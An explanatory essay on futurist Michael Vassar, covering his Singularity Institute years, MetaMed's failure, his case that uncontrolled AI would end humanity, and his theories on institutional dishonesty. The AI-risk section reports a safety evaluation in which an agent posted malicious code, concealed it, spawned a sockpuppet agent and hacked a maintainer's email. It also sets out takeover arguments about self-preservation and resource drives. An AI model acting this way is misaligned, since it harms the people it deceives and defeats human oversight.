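# Michael Vassar's views on AI risk, institutions and the rationalist movement

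## Who is Michael Vassar, and what did he do at the Singularity Institute and MetaMed?

Michael Vassar is an American futurist and entrepreneur. From 2009 to January 2012 he was president of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He then co-founded MetaMed, which researched individual patients' illnesses for a fee until it closed in 2015.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. He came to see superhuman AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Come With Us If You Want to Live*, the journalist Sam Frank's 2015 report for Harper's Magazine, shows how even an AI without malice could be dangerous. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an imaginary AI whose top goal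 is to make paper clips, and which ends up using people's atoms as raw material. The institute's remedy was Friendly AI, its name for a highly capable AI whose goals are good for people. Yudkowsky thought that designing one would take unusually rational people, and in 2006 he began a long series of blog posts on human error and how to correct it. The posts became the core of the website LessWrong, and the people and organisations that grew up around the site are the rationalist community. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. Vassar shared its central fear that AI developed without due caution would almost certainly end humanity, though he thought other problems were harder.

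### Before the presidency

According to Frank, Vassar went to college at seventeen and then worked as an actuary and a teacher, in nanotechnology and in the Peace Corps. He also founded Sir Groovy, a start-up that licensed music. His biography in the *Advisory Board* of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with technological catastrophes, adds that the college was Penn State and that he had been a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, since he read a book on genetics at seven. At the time of that biography, well before he ran the Singularity Institute, he lived in New York and split his time between Sir Groovy and raising money for the institute. In the summer of 2007 he brought in a $200,000 challenge grant, which a donor offers to encourage others to give.

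His early writing was about nanotechnology. Edge's short biography *Michael Vassar* credits him with a special report, "Corporate Cornucopia", for a task force of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and with papers on the risks of advanced molecular manufacturing, written with the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. Molecular manufacturing would mean building products by placing individual molecules. He and Freitas also drew up the Lifeboat Foundation's 2006 NanoShield proposal for defence against dangerous nanotechnology.

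"Corporate Cornucopia" asked what would happen if companies developed the technology. Vassar expected them to move much more slowly than a simple forecast would suggest. Such a forecast, based on the product's value, the years until it paid off and a discount for risk, would predict a race to build it. He pointed to the motives for preventing unrestricted use of such a technology and to the uncertainty of any particular attempt. By this reasoning, something can be worth a fortune and still not attract the investment its value would justify, a point he should have remembered at MetaMed.

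Vassar joked about his background in a comment under one of Yudkowsky's stories, saying that the institute had just hired a president "FROM a branch of the film industry". In another early comment, he wrote that he had put substantial effort into planning for economic collapse but ignored most futuristic disasters, since most of them "can't practically be planned for". He was probably talking about personal preparations. The comment is still odd coming from someone about to lead an organisation devoted to one such disaster, and it is an early sign that he worried about more than AI.

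### What the institute did under him, and who did it

In *Introducing Myself*, published in February 2009, Vassar told supporters that he would look for promising outside scholars to support with grants and recruit research fellows to work at the institute. His model for the outside scholars was Shane Legg, who had won a prize from the institute's Canadian branch for his work on machine superintelligence. Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010.

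The most visible product of Vassar's time was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of technology that Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel had started at Stanford in 2006. Under Vassar it met in New York in 2009, San Francisco in 2010 and New York again in 2011, and he spoke at all three. Speakers included AI researchers, philosophers, biologists and popular figures such as the magician James Randi. Legg and his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke in 2010.

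MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) thanked Vassar for making the Summit "such a valuable cultural asset" that Singularity University, which teaches courses on new technology, offered to buy it in late 2011. The sale closed in December 2012. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a future Friendly AI team, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). That newsletter also thanked the Summit's organiser, Amy Willey, who evidently did much of the practical work. The sale is better evidence of the Summit's worth than the compliment to Vassar, since letters of thanks tend to be generous.

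The visiting fellows programme was more the work of Vassar's colleagues than his own. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009), Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, wrote that fifteen LessWrong readers had spent that summer in a big house in Santa Clara with whiteboards and a set of projects for reducing existential risk. She invited others to join on a rolling basis. According to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), fellows stayed for between a week and three months, and the institute paid for their flights, room and board. One fellow, Mike, told the blogger xuenay that Vassar had compared the house to a university, and said he agreed. By 2011 Jasen Murray, a staff member, was running the programme.

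Murray was also the main speaker in the best surviving account of who did what. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed him and others at the institute and published the notes after Murray, Willey and Vassar had sent corrections (Karnofsky 2011). The descriptions of Vassar's plans in the notes therefore come from his colleagues, though he had a chance to object. Yudkowsky was turning his blog posts into books, Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals, and Willey ran operations. The institute spent about $500,000 a year and had received between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Vassar earned about $60,000 and Yudkowsky $80,000.

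Vassar's own project at that point, which had nothing to do with AI, was to assemble a panel of recognised experts he called the Persistent Problems Group. It would make sense of the research on subjects that matter to everyone but that few people understand well, such as nutrition, and tell readers what the studies had and had not established. It would also demonstrate that "skill at making sense of the world" exists. As Murray understood it, the group would also run experiments with promising young scientists, whom it would free from teaching and grant applications. The staff told Karnofsky that Vassar was interested in moving the institute towards organising good thinkers to work on problems beyond AI, and that the group might or might not remain part of the institute.

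The idea addressed a criticism that Karnofsky had been making for a year. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), written after he talked with Vassar, he said that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He argued in the comments that projects with tangible results in the short or medium term are more accountable and easier to check against reality. He was sharper in the 2011 interview, saying that if the institute really had people of rare insight and rationality, they should be able to achieve things that outsiders would find impressive, and he saw few such achievements. The staff replied that the Persistent Problems Group would be one way to prove their competence.

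Even Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had become a donor to the institute, described its output in similar terms when he spoke to Karnofsky by telephone that May. Karnofsky asked whether the institute had produced papers or tools that would help to make AI friendly. Tallinn replied that he knew little of its research and that its most important contribution, "by far", was to point out the problem in the first place (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). That was a real contribution, since by his account AI developers were often unaware of the problem, but it was hard to show to a sceptic as proof of unusual skill.

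Vassar left after the October 2011 Summit, and Luke Muehlhauser became executive director. The institute then had seven staff, roughly $500,000 in the bank and an annual payroll of $350,000, according to *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity*. Vassar formally gave up the presidency in January 2012 to work for his new company, which MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012) calls Personalized Medicine. A year later the newsletters were calling it Panacea Research, and it opened to the public in March 2013 as MetaMed.

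### MetaMed and the case for reason

Vassar founded MetaMed with Tallinn, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nevin Freeman. Tallinn was chairman, Mowshowitz chief executive and Vassar chief science officer. Thiel put in $500,000. Many of the staff had learned to argue on LessWrong. According to a news report that HealthWorks Collective carried in July 2013, Vassar got the idea for MetaMed at the institute, where he worked with outstanding scientists and came to think society underused them. He told the reporter that the service was for people who had already spent tens of thousands of dollars on medicine, had been disappointed, and "still believe in science and values".

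Clients gave MetaMed their medical records and a question. A team that might include doctors, data scientists and librarians read the published research, weighed its quality and wrote a report on what the illness might be, how far to trust the test results and which treatments had good evidence. The company advertised reports from $5,000 at its launch. Frank writes that a literature review cost $25,000 and a personalised study cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Insurers generally did not cover these fees.

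Vassar said openly that health was only part of MetaMed's purpose. He told Frank that the company could save a great many lives, but that what mattered was the signal, "the 'Hey! Reason works!'", and added, "It's not really about medicine." He believed that only about one person in three thousand still had a set of thinking skills that people assume are common. He thought a company that got rich by using those skills to beat ordinary medicine would show everyone else what they had lost. He wanted to raise a hundred million dollars or a billion, partly so that Thiel would notice his mistake in not investing more. Like the Persistent Problems Group, MetaMed was meant to help people with hard questions about health and, by succeeding, to advertise a way of thinking.

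For the advertisement to work, MetaMed first had to find better answers than its clients' doctors had found. Clients then had to recognise that the answers were better and pay for them. Finally, outsiders had to notice the company's success and credit it to good reasoning rather than to luck or salesmanship.

### Why it failed

In *The Thing and the Symbolic Representation of The Thing*, written the year MetaMed closed, Zvi Mowshowitz says the company's central bet was that people who believed information might save their lives would pay at least a small fraction of what it was worth to them. He considers the bet "conclusively falsified". Most people the company approached did not believe its pitch. Well over a hundred said they did, but the majority of those still did not buy. Those who bought usually chose a project far too small for their problem and haggled to shrink it further.

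The reports disappointed many clients. Mowshowitz writes that the company took over a year and more than forty cases to see that clients were judging a report by whether it looked expensive. One client's model of a good report was a glossy, colourful packet that was out of date and lacked the information the client needed. MetaMed responded by putting more and more effort into handsome layouts and grey-haired doctors who spoke with authority, hoping to deliver the real research along with them. Mowshowitz takes his explanation from the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that people buy health care largely to show themselves and others that they care.

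Mowshowitz's explanation has some merit, but he is a chief executive explaining why customers did not want his product, and he admits he is biased about the quality of the research. The sales evidence is also weaker than he suggests. People who told a salesman they believed him and then kept their $5,000 may have had doubts and been too polite to say so. A very sick person has reason to hesitate over a bill of that size from a company with no track record, whatever he or she wants to signal.

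Another member of the founding team later gave a more ordinary explanation, which was that MetaMed tried to do too many things at once. It sold lifestyle advice to the healthy, treatment plans based on genes, checks for doctors' errors and help in getting experimental drugs, and it also tried to automate diagnosis. Several of these turned out to offer little benefit. Doctors seldom made the obvious mistakes that the founders had expected to catch, and genes rarely changed which treatment was best. Automated diagnosis depended so heavily on how a person framed each problem that it needed an impractical amount of human labour. The team did find cases where standard treatment lagged behind the research, such as doses of a gout drug that were too low, but it was hard to build a large business on them. The company also had too little expertise in biology, and this founder had been too embarrassed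 about being a layman to approach prominent experts. Tallinn's explanation was that MetaMed never handled enough cases to learn from its results and improve.

If Mowshowitz is right, the company may have reasoned well about medicine and still could not have sent the signal Vassar wanted, because buyers were not looking at the quality of the reasoning. But his account is also awkward for founders who were supposed to have a special skill at making sense of the world. Hanson had been Yudkowsky's co-blogger and a speaker at the 2009 Summit, and rationalists knew his theory of health care before MetaMed sold any reports. The founders therefore had a good theory of their own market available and bet half a million dollars of Thiel's money against it. The company's lack of focus counts more directly against their judgement. Neither Mowshowitz's account nor the lack of focus shows whether clients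 got better medical answers than they would have got elsewhere, and Mowshowitz concedes that nobody will ever know for sure.

When MetaMed launched, a LessWrong reader asked whether the community should commit in advance to revising its faith in its own methods by a fixed amount once the result was known. Vassar replied "Definitely", and left the amount to others. Another reader objected that more than 95 percent of start-ups fail, so a single case can teach very little. That is true if the methods are expected to help only modestly. Suppose that 5 percent of start-ups succeed and that rationalist methods double the rate to 10 percent. Failure then has a probability of 95 percent if the methods are useless and 90 percent if they work, so someone who was 50 percent confident in the methods should drop to about 49 percent. But Vassar was talking about a billion-dollar company and a public vindication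 of reason. Someone who expected his methods to give such a company an even chance of success should drop from 50 percent to about 34. MetaMed's failure is therefore very weak evidence against the claim that careful thinking helps a little in business, but considerably stronger evidence against the claim Vassar hoped to prove.

According to Mowshowitz, Vassar speculated that what MetaMed had encountered in medicine had also taken over giant sections of the economy. On this view, many or even most products now exist primarily as symbols of themselves, and only secondarily, if at all, as the thing the customer is paying for.

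## Why did he expect uncontrolled AI to end humanity, yet call other problems harder?

While still at MetaMed, Vassar gave a short filmed talk to Big Think, which publishes interviews with experts. The video is undated, but he speaks of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as recent. He says that if people invent AI of greater-than-human general intelligence "without due caution", it is "all but certain" that humanity will soon be extinct. He then says that the main threat, ahead of AI, is that people have no quick and dependable way to agree on conclusions as plain as that one.

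### The argument for extinction

Vassar starts with a value function, a rule that ranks possible states of the world from worse to better. An AI with such a function chooses whatever action it expects to lead to the best-ranked result. He takes this picture from the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the 1940s they proved that if a person's preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways (for instance, the person never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A), then one can give each outcome x a number u(x) so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. A gamble's expected value is the sum of p(x)u(x) over all outcomes, where p(x) is the probability of x.

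He then argues that a value function "uniquely specifies some configuration of matter in the universe", the arrangement that ranks highest. An AI with enough power would try to create that arrangement. It will remake the world in a way that does not preserve what people value unless its designers have made sure that the arrangement is also one people would want. He says this would take a great deal of planning.

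Vassar leaves others to explain some of the premises. He mentions the "basic AI drives" of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro but does not list them. Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself, keep its goals from being changed, acquire resources and improve itself. Bostrom made a similar argument and added that a very intelligent system could in principle have almost any goal, good or bad. These premises explain why an AI with the wrong goals would kill people rather than ignore them. In Bostrom's paper-clip example, people occupy land and use energy that could go into making paper clips, and they might switch the AI off. The AI also never has enough paper clips, because it always prefers to have one more.

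Vassar also takes it for granted that AI will go well beyond human ability. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue for this assumption in *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to AI risk. They point out that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

He thinks only a major surprise or a "concerted integrated effort" could prevent uncontrolled AI from ending humanity. Otherwise, he thinks nobody can "intelligently, honestly, and reasonably be uncertain about" the conclusion that it will.

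That is too strong, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes an agent whose preferences are already consistent. It does not show that the AI companies build will have consistent preferences, or that those preferences will be about how all the matter in the universe is arranged. An AI with perfectly consistent preferences could prefer to answer the question it is given and then stop. The usual reply is that developers will not want to build such modest systems. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, said in 2025 that people tend to adopt the techniques that produce AIs with larger effects, and that an AI with large enough effects would take over. She may well be right, but this is a prediction about what developers will do, which nobody can settle by analysis alone.

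Bensinger and colleagues are more careful than Vassar. They call it "very likely" that superhuman AI will be goal-oriented and "very likely" that its goals will be wrong. If "very likely" means 90 percent each time, the chance of both is 81 percent. That would be an appalling risk to take with everyone's life, but someone could still reasonably be uncertain about the outcome.

There is now some evidence from real systems, and it is mixed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Field (2026) recounts the case in *'Sock puppets'*. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the code's maintainers got in the way, it hid what it had done,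 created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to argue for the change, and hacked a maintainer's email. The agent deceived people because they were obstacles to its goal, although nobody had given it a goal of deceiving them, as one would expect from Omohundro's argument.

Some researchers who know the argument well, however, have become less worried. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He did so even while assuming that methods for giving AI the right goals improve no further. If he is right, giving AI those goals takes much less planning than Vassar supposed, which may be the kind of major surprise that Vassar's own argument allows for. Either way, his earlier estimate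 makes it hard to claim that he never understood the reasoning.

### Why he thought other problems were harder

Vassar told Big Think that risks from biotechnology and the economy are much less likely than AI to cause extinction within a few years, but are more immediate and "much, much, much more complicated". They are harder in the sense that judging an engineered virus or a fragile banking system requires weighing many conflicting facts, whereas a person can work out the danger of AI from a few general premises.

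His evidence that society cannot do this is how it treated Bostrom. Vassar says that Bostrom understood the basic concerns about AI about twenty years before the talk, and wrote about them well enough to convince any thoughtful and open-minded reader. Ten years later, the case was complete enough to convince even people who would not think for themselves but would check someone else's reasoning. Bostrom then had to spend another decade becoming the director of a prestigious institute at Oxford and writing a meticulous book, and still convinced only a minority of the most capable thinkers. Vassar considers the question about as hard as Plato's puzzle about how one thing can be bigger than a second and smaller than a third.

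He concludes that institutions that failed such an easy test are not qualified to deal with the harder risks and "ought not to do so". He therefore sees building institutions that can take in both argument and evidence as humanity's highest priority in the long run. The Persistent Problems Group and MetaMed look like early attempts to build such institutions.

The story about Bostrom is plausible. Frank notes that Elon Musk tweeted his worry about digital superintelligence after reading *Superintelligence*, and many people wait for a respectable source before they take up a strange idea. Some may have agreed with Bostrom earlier and kept quiet, a form of preference falsification, which Vassar discussed in Clearer Thinking's *Preference Falsification and Postmodernism (with Michael Vassar)* (2021). But Bostrom's arguments improved as his prestige grew. The book was longer and more rigorous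 than his papers of the 1990s, so readers may have responded to its arguments rather than to his job title.

AI itself also changed. Someone in 1995 could accept that a superhuman AI would be deadly and still ignore the matter, because such a machine seemed very far off. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, seems to have changed his mind partly because superhuman AI now looks closer. Field reports that he and his colleagues had assumed throughout his career that it would be good for neural networks to become smarter than people. He now says that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it.

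The warning now has about as much prestige as a scientific opinion can get. The three most cited living AI scientists, Hinton among them, signed a public statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Christiano went further in Toronto. In *Driverless*, the journalist Paul Wells (2026) quotes him as saying that the chance of an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth as humans are today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. This is a weaker claim than Vassar's, since a takeover might leave people alive. Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member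 puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he wants AI labs to stop working on better algorithms immediately.

These endorsements did not remove most of the main obstacle, which suggests that it was not a lack of prestige. An article for Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes how policymakers shifted their focus away from existential risk at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, and supports the shift for now. It treats the threat as real but less urgent than other risks from AI.

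Other critics, including Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), disagree about the substance. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but reject the idea that a superintelligence would sweep aside everything in its way. They argue that the pace of change will be limited by how slowly people and organisations adapt. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) against treating AI as something like a separate species.

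They dispute the assumption "given sufficient power" in Vassar's argument, which he never defends in the talk. The medical example does little to weaken it, because an AI acting against people's wishes would not wait for a regulator's approval. Their doubts about whether AI can soon improve itself without human help are more relevant. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Whether or not that evidence is convincing, the objection is factual, and citing Christiano's reputation does not rebut it.

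Vassar could reply that he never promised agreement, since he said most people remained unconvinced even after Bostrom became famous. But then the theory would fit either result, because converts would count as evidence that people defer to prestige and holdouts as evidence that people cannot reason.

His inference from AI to other risks is also doubtful. Institutions learn largely from trial and error, as when aviation regulators study crashes and health agencies study outbreaks. They can't learn to prevent human extinction this way, so they may handle it worse than a messier problem that produces frequent small accidents, even if extinction is simpler for a philosopher to analyze.

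### The three countdowns

When Vassar met Frank in 2013, he already saw AI as one of several dangers, which he described as "countdowns" running at once on different time scales. In the first, postmodern ideas undermine civilisation until everything breaks down. In the second, modern industrial civilisation destroys the environment or kills everyone in a nuclear war. In the third, that same civilisation learns "to critique itself fully" and creates an AI it cannot control.

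The third countdown is in tension with the rest of his work. If better reasoning brings uncontrollable AI closer, then spreading it, as MetaMed was meant to do, could shorten the time left. Vassar told Frank that he was trying to find ways of "disentangling all of that", so he probably saw the problem. He called the task harder than making a billion dollars, though perhaps not as hard as founding the Roman Empire.

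Vassar estimated that one person in three thousand could still reason well, and he placed his hopes in those people. There would have been roughly 100,000 of them in the United States at the time. He gave Frank no test for this ability and no source for the number, so nobody can check the estimate.

These people were to lead the way through a "fairly total cultural transition" that he expected between about 2020 and 2035, because older people would eventually become too old, "too technologically obsolete and too bankrupt" to stay in charge. Power would pass to the young and disorganised people he associated with the Occupy protests of 2011, and it would help if they had learned to value argument by then. He thought the old institutions could not stay as they were. They might break down, or their leaders might hand them over.

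Nearly seven years into that period, parts of the forecast can be checked. The countdowns had no dates, so they can't be shown to be late. Vassar did give dates for the transition, but he never said what would count as one, and almost any fifteen years of modern history contain something that would qualify. The handover between generations is easier to judge, and so far it is patchy. People younger than Vassar run OpenAI and Anthropic, while the president of the United States is eighty. AI is certainly changing how people work and learn, but the causes he described were ageing and bankruptcy, so he probably shouldn't get credit for predicting it.

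### What he has said since

By 2023 Vassar was talking at least as much about trust as about technology. He and his host began that year's *Michael Vassar; Good vs. Evil*, an episode of The Vance Crowe Podcast, by discussing the credibility of information and institutions in the digital age. A much fuller record of his views on AI is a conversation that Zack Davis, a rationalist writer, recorded on 2 October 2025 with Vassar, Taylor and Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter who was writing a book about the movement. The conversation is more than a year old, and Vassar may have changed his mind since.

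Vassar still expected uncontrolled AI to end humanity. Discussing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a new book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, he said that the probability in its title was "essentially certainty". He now relied more on intuition than on decision theory. The danger of building machines that replace us had been obvious, he said, to the people who told the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice in ancient Greece and to the readers of *Frankenstein*. He conceded that "obvious things can be false", but it puzzled him that people acted as if this one were false and never explained why. That complaint does not apply to Kapoor and his colleagues, who do explain their reasons.

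He had also refined his account of who fails to listen. He and Yudkowsky had found, he said, that cab drivers and people in shops responded to the argument more reasonably than educated people did, which was why the book existed. He said ordinary people felt strongly that humanity should not make itself extinct, while members of the elite tended to shrug and call it the cycle of life. If so, the elite response is strange, but the cab drivers had only agreed that extinction would be bad, which is much easier to accept than the claim that AI will cause it.

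He also did not think that fame had gone to the right people. He told Metz that Kurzweil had made predictions that seemed ridiculous but came true, yet Yudkowsky had become more famous without a comparable record. Demand for apocalyptic warnings was growing faster than credit for being right. Ten years earlier he had complained that a sound warning could not get a hearing without prestige. He now thought the warning about AI had gained prestige for poor reasons.

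Metz asked how the chance that AI would kill him that day compared with the chance that a brick would fall on his head, then changed the comparison to a car accident. Taylor proposed a rough estimate that assumed superintelligence would arrive at a random moment in the next hundred years. The chance of it arriving on any given day would then be about one in 36,500, and the risk of dying from it that day would be that figure multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone. Vassar said that the risk from a car was much lower. He was right on those assumptions, since an average American's chance of dying on the road on a given day is around one in three million.

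But he did not really hold those assumptions. When Metz suggested that dangerous AI might be "really, really far away", Vassar answered, "Yes, that's what we think." He objected that Yudkowsky was applying the old argument to present-day machines, which Vassar was not doing. A few months earlier, as Davis remembered it, Vassar had also dismissed the evaluator METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. He reasoned that if they were sound, there should have been more impressive commercial uses of AI agents. That objection is much weaker now, because in 2026 companies have used agents for large software projects that once took teams of engineers many months. Christiano's three-year warning is about the successors to these systems.

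Vassar's long timeline helps explain why he could be almost certain that superhuman AI would be fatal and still spend his time on another problem, which he thought would arrive first. He said that powerful people had at least paid lip service to truth in 2008 and now openly rejected it. He told Metz that the important question was what people who do not assume there is an objective truth are doing, and how to keep them from killing everyone. AI was hypothetical and did not exist yet, he said, but "you are real" and "I know that you might kill me."

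## How does he think institutions come to suppress the truth?

Vassar's explanation starts with what institutions reward. In LessWrong comments posted as michael_vassar2, he argued that competition improves some kinds of work and ruins others. Few Amazon warehouse workers pack boxes for the love of it, and they can't easily cheat, so competition for pay and status gets more boxes packed. People who produce knowledge, and especially people who judge it, often care about the work for its own sake but can cheat easily. More competition there replaces necessary work with skilful fraud. He pointed out that nobody wants judges or generals to maximise profit, and he thought relying on drug companies for new medicines, or on an ever more commercial academia for knowledge, was not much better.

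This part of his view is close to standard economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an employer pays for the part of a job that is easy to measure, workers tend to neglect the rest. Research is harder to check than shipping, because a customer who gets the wrong box complains, while a reader rarely finds out that a researcher ran twenty analyses and published the one that worked.

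Vassar also claimed that such bad incentives are no accident. Some groups benefit when everyone shares accurate information and others lose by it, and he thought the losers had long been working against it unopposed. This claim does not follow from the argument about competition. A university that stopped counting its staff's publications might fall in the rankings, so it may keep counting even if everyone there would prefer another system. To show that somebody wants the bad incentives, Vassar would have to show that somebody defends them when others try to change them.

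### Silence and incuriosity

A group that gains from bad information still needs other people to go along with it. Vassar thinks it gets their cooperation through preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for claiming in public to believe or want things that one privately does not. As Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* explains, a policy that most people privately oppose can survive because it looks popular. In a 2021 conversation with Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Vassar added that when power shifts, large numbers of people change their position at once and claim they always held the new one.

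He illustrated this with a Chinese story about an ambitious adviser who brings a deer to court, praises it as a horse, and then kills the courtiers who do not join in. The obvious lie shows the adviser who will follow his lead, which a true statement could not do because anyone would agree with it.

Vassar thinks that even people who falsify their views only a little start to trust their own senses and feelings less, and come to sense that there are things they should not investigate, mainly power and especially how it gives people false beliefs. His LessWrong comments suggest a reason. If every truth can lead to other truths, someone with a secret has to discourage inference in general. A manager who hides one bad figure, for example, can't let anyone add up the others. Vassar was writing about people who treat methods of reasoning as a toolbox to choose from, and he suspected them of hiding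 something. Another user, Paul, replied that people usually can't explain their choice of tool because it rests on many small patterns that are hard to put into words. Paul's explanation seems better for most ordinary cases.

Vassar estimated how common preference falsification is from figures he credited to the investor Paul Graham. In the McCarthy era, 84 percent of Americans said they felt free to speak their minds, and now only 60 percent do. The share who did not say so therefore rose 2.5-fold, from 16 percent to 40 percent, and Vassar concluded that preference falsification is perhaps two to three times as common as in the darkest days of the Cold War. He called the survey question "terrible", but thought it was probably terrible in much the same way both times.

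His arithmetic agrees well with *Keeping Your Mouth Shut* (2023), by the political scientists Gibson and Sutherland, which found that the share of Americans who do not feel free to express their views had tripled. *Reluctance to Speak Your Mind* (Gibson, 2025) puts the share at 13 percent in 1954 and 46 percent in 2020, a rise of about 3.5 times. *Freedom of Expression in Interpersonal Interactions* gives 40 percent for 2019, and that survey is probably the source of Graham's 60.

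The question asks people whether they feel as free to say what they think as they did in the past, so it measures change within a person's own life. The answers cannot show that people are less free now than they were in 1954. A communist who had kept quiet since the 1930s could truthfully have answered yes that year. *What Would You Say?* adds that freedom of speech has become a partisan subject, which makes the answers even harder to interpret.

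Gibson has a better comparison, from surveys that asked about five audiences, including family and co-workers. In 1987, 72 percent of Americans felt free to express their views to all five. In 2022, only 23.5 percent did. The wording changed slightly between the surveys, and the later figure counts even mild worry as a lack of freedom, but a fall that large is probably real.

Keeping quiet is also different from professing something false. The think tank Populace has tried to measure the difference with list experiments, which Axios' *America's secret opinions* (2024) describes. Researchers typically give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, then ask only how many statements each person agrees with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30 percent agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit it. The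 researchers then compare that percentage with the answers to a direct question. Weigel's *Todd Rose knows your private opinions* reports that in 2025, 47 percent of Americans publicly supported DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, and 37 percent supported it privately.

A ten-point gap matters in politics, but it falls far short of Vassar's claim that normal behaviour is preference falsification, so complete that people cease to have beliefs at all. He could reply, correctly, that a list experiment only detects opinions people know they are hiding. But he would then need other evidence for the falsification people are unaware of, and he did not give Greenberg any.

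The surveys also do not show that anyone organised the silence. In *Self-censorship and the 'spiral of silence'* (2025), Gibson attributes it to a determined minority that attacks people who express a certain view. Those people go quiet, so others who share the view hear less support for it and wrongly conclude that they are outnumbered. This requires some aggressive critics, but no one has to plan the result or profit from it.

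### From mistakes to conflict

Vassar explains how people respond to this with the distinction between mistake theory and conflict theory, which Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent rationalist blogger, took from one of his commenters and popularized in 2018. Mistake theory is the view that social problems come mainly from error and that better information and debate can solve them, while conflict theory is the view that they come mainly from groups struggling for power and resources. In Alexander's *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, mistake theorists worry that a higher minimum wage might hurt the poor, so they want more research, while conflict theorists suspect that the rich have hired the researcher.

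Vassar connects the two theories to whether people believe that the world is procedurally just. He told Greenberg that being born with few abilities is unfair but not unjust. Procedural injustice happens when the people who run a system routinely break its rules, as when a court ignores the law it is supposed to apply. He first said that believing in an unjust world means thinking that courts are "trying to be unjust", but a little later he said that intention is beside the point and only the procedures matter. He never chose between these quite different claims.

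He thinks everyone is born a mistake theorist, since a baby has to trust people to survive. Seeing or suffering procedural injustice destroys the belief that the rules work. People who lose that belief also trust their perceptions and memories less, which makes them easier to manipulate. Others can then put them in what the anthropologist Gregory Bateson called a double bind, in which a person faces conflicting demands and can't point out the conflict. Vassar's example is a patient locked up in a psychiatric hospital for saying something reasonable. If the staff treat the patient's protests as symptoms, explaining the mistake makes things worse. To get out, the patient has to stop treating the confinement as a mistake and work out what the staff want to hear.

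Bateson proposed the double bind in the 1950s as a cause of schizophrenia, and later research has not supported this. Vassar's use of the idea does not depend on Bateson's claim, because a double bind can trap people without making them ill. But Vassar has no evidence for the whole sequence from injustice to conflict theory. Many people lose a court case they should have won and still believe in courts, and others learn conflict theory from their parents or from Marx.

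Vassar also distinguishes mistake theorists from conflict theorists too sharply. He guessed that Alexander and Greenberg were each among the most extreme one in a million mistake theorists. But Alexander had ended his essay less sure of mistake theory than before. In *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), he wrote that everyone combines the two theories, and that a mistake theorist who failed to notice self-interested groups "would be an extraordinary idiot".

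### The blocked hospital study

Vassar's main example is *My IRB Nightmare* (2017), Alexander's account of trying to do research as a junior doctor. An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on people. Doctors at Alexander's hospital were diagnosing bipolar disorder with a questionnaire labelled in big letters as not for diagnosis. He wanted to give it to about a hundred patients and compare the results with a senior doctor's full assessment.

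The board wanted the study's name on the consent form, which would have told patients what the questions were looking for. It also wanted a paragraph about the risks of answering them. It insisted on signatures in pen, though the hospital did not let psychiatric patients have pens. It later required special consent before the two doctors could look at diagnoses they had written themselves. Alexander had planned to finish in three months. After two years he had about seventy usable cases, an auditor found twenty-seven infractions, and he gave up. He warns that he pieced the story together from memory and left some of it vague on purpose.

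Alexander blames bureaucracy. He thinks the research department did everything it could within the rules, and that the rules mostly hurt people without a team of clerks. Vassar instead sees "somewhat spontaneous large-scale coordination" to stop the study. He argues that the hospital was drugging people, and in some cases locking them up, on the basis of diagnoses it had no right to make. He considers these serious crimes, and thinks people who are committing serious crimes will try to stop an investigation without needing to plan it together. Most of them, he said, would have believed they were protecting Alexander, who would get into more trouble the more he revealed.

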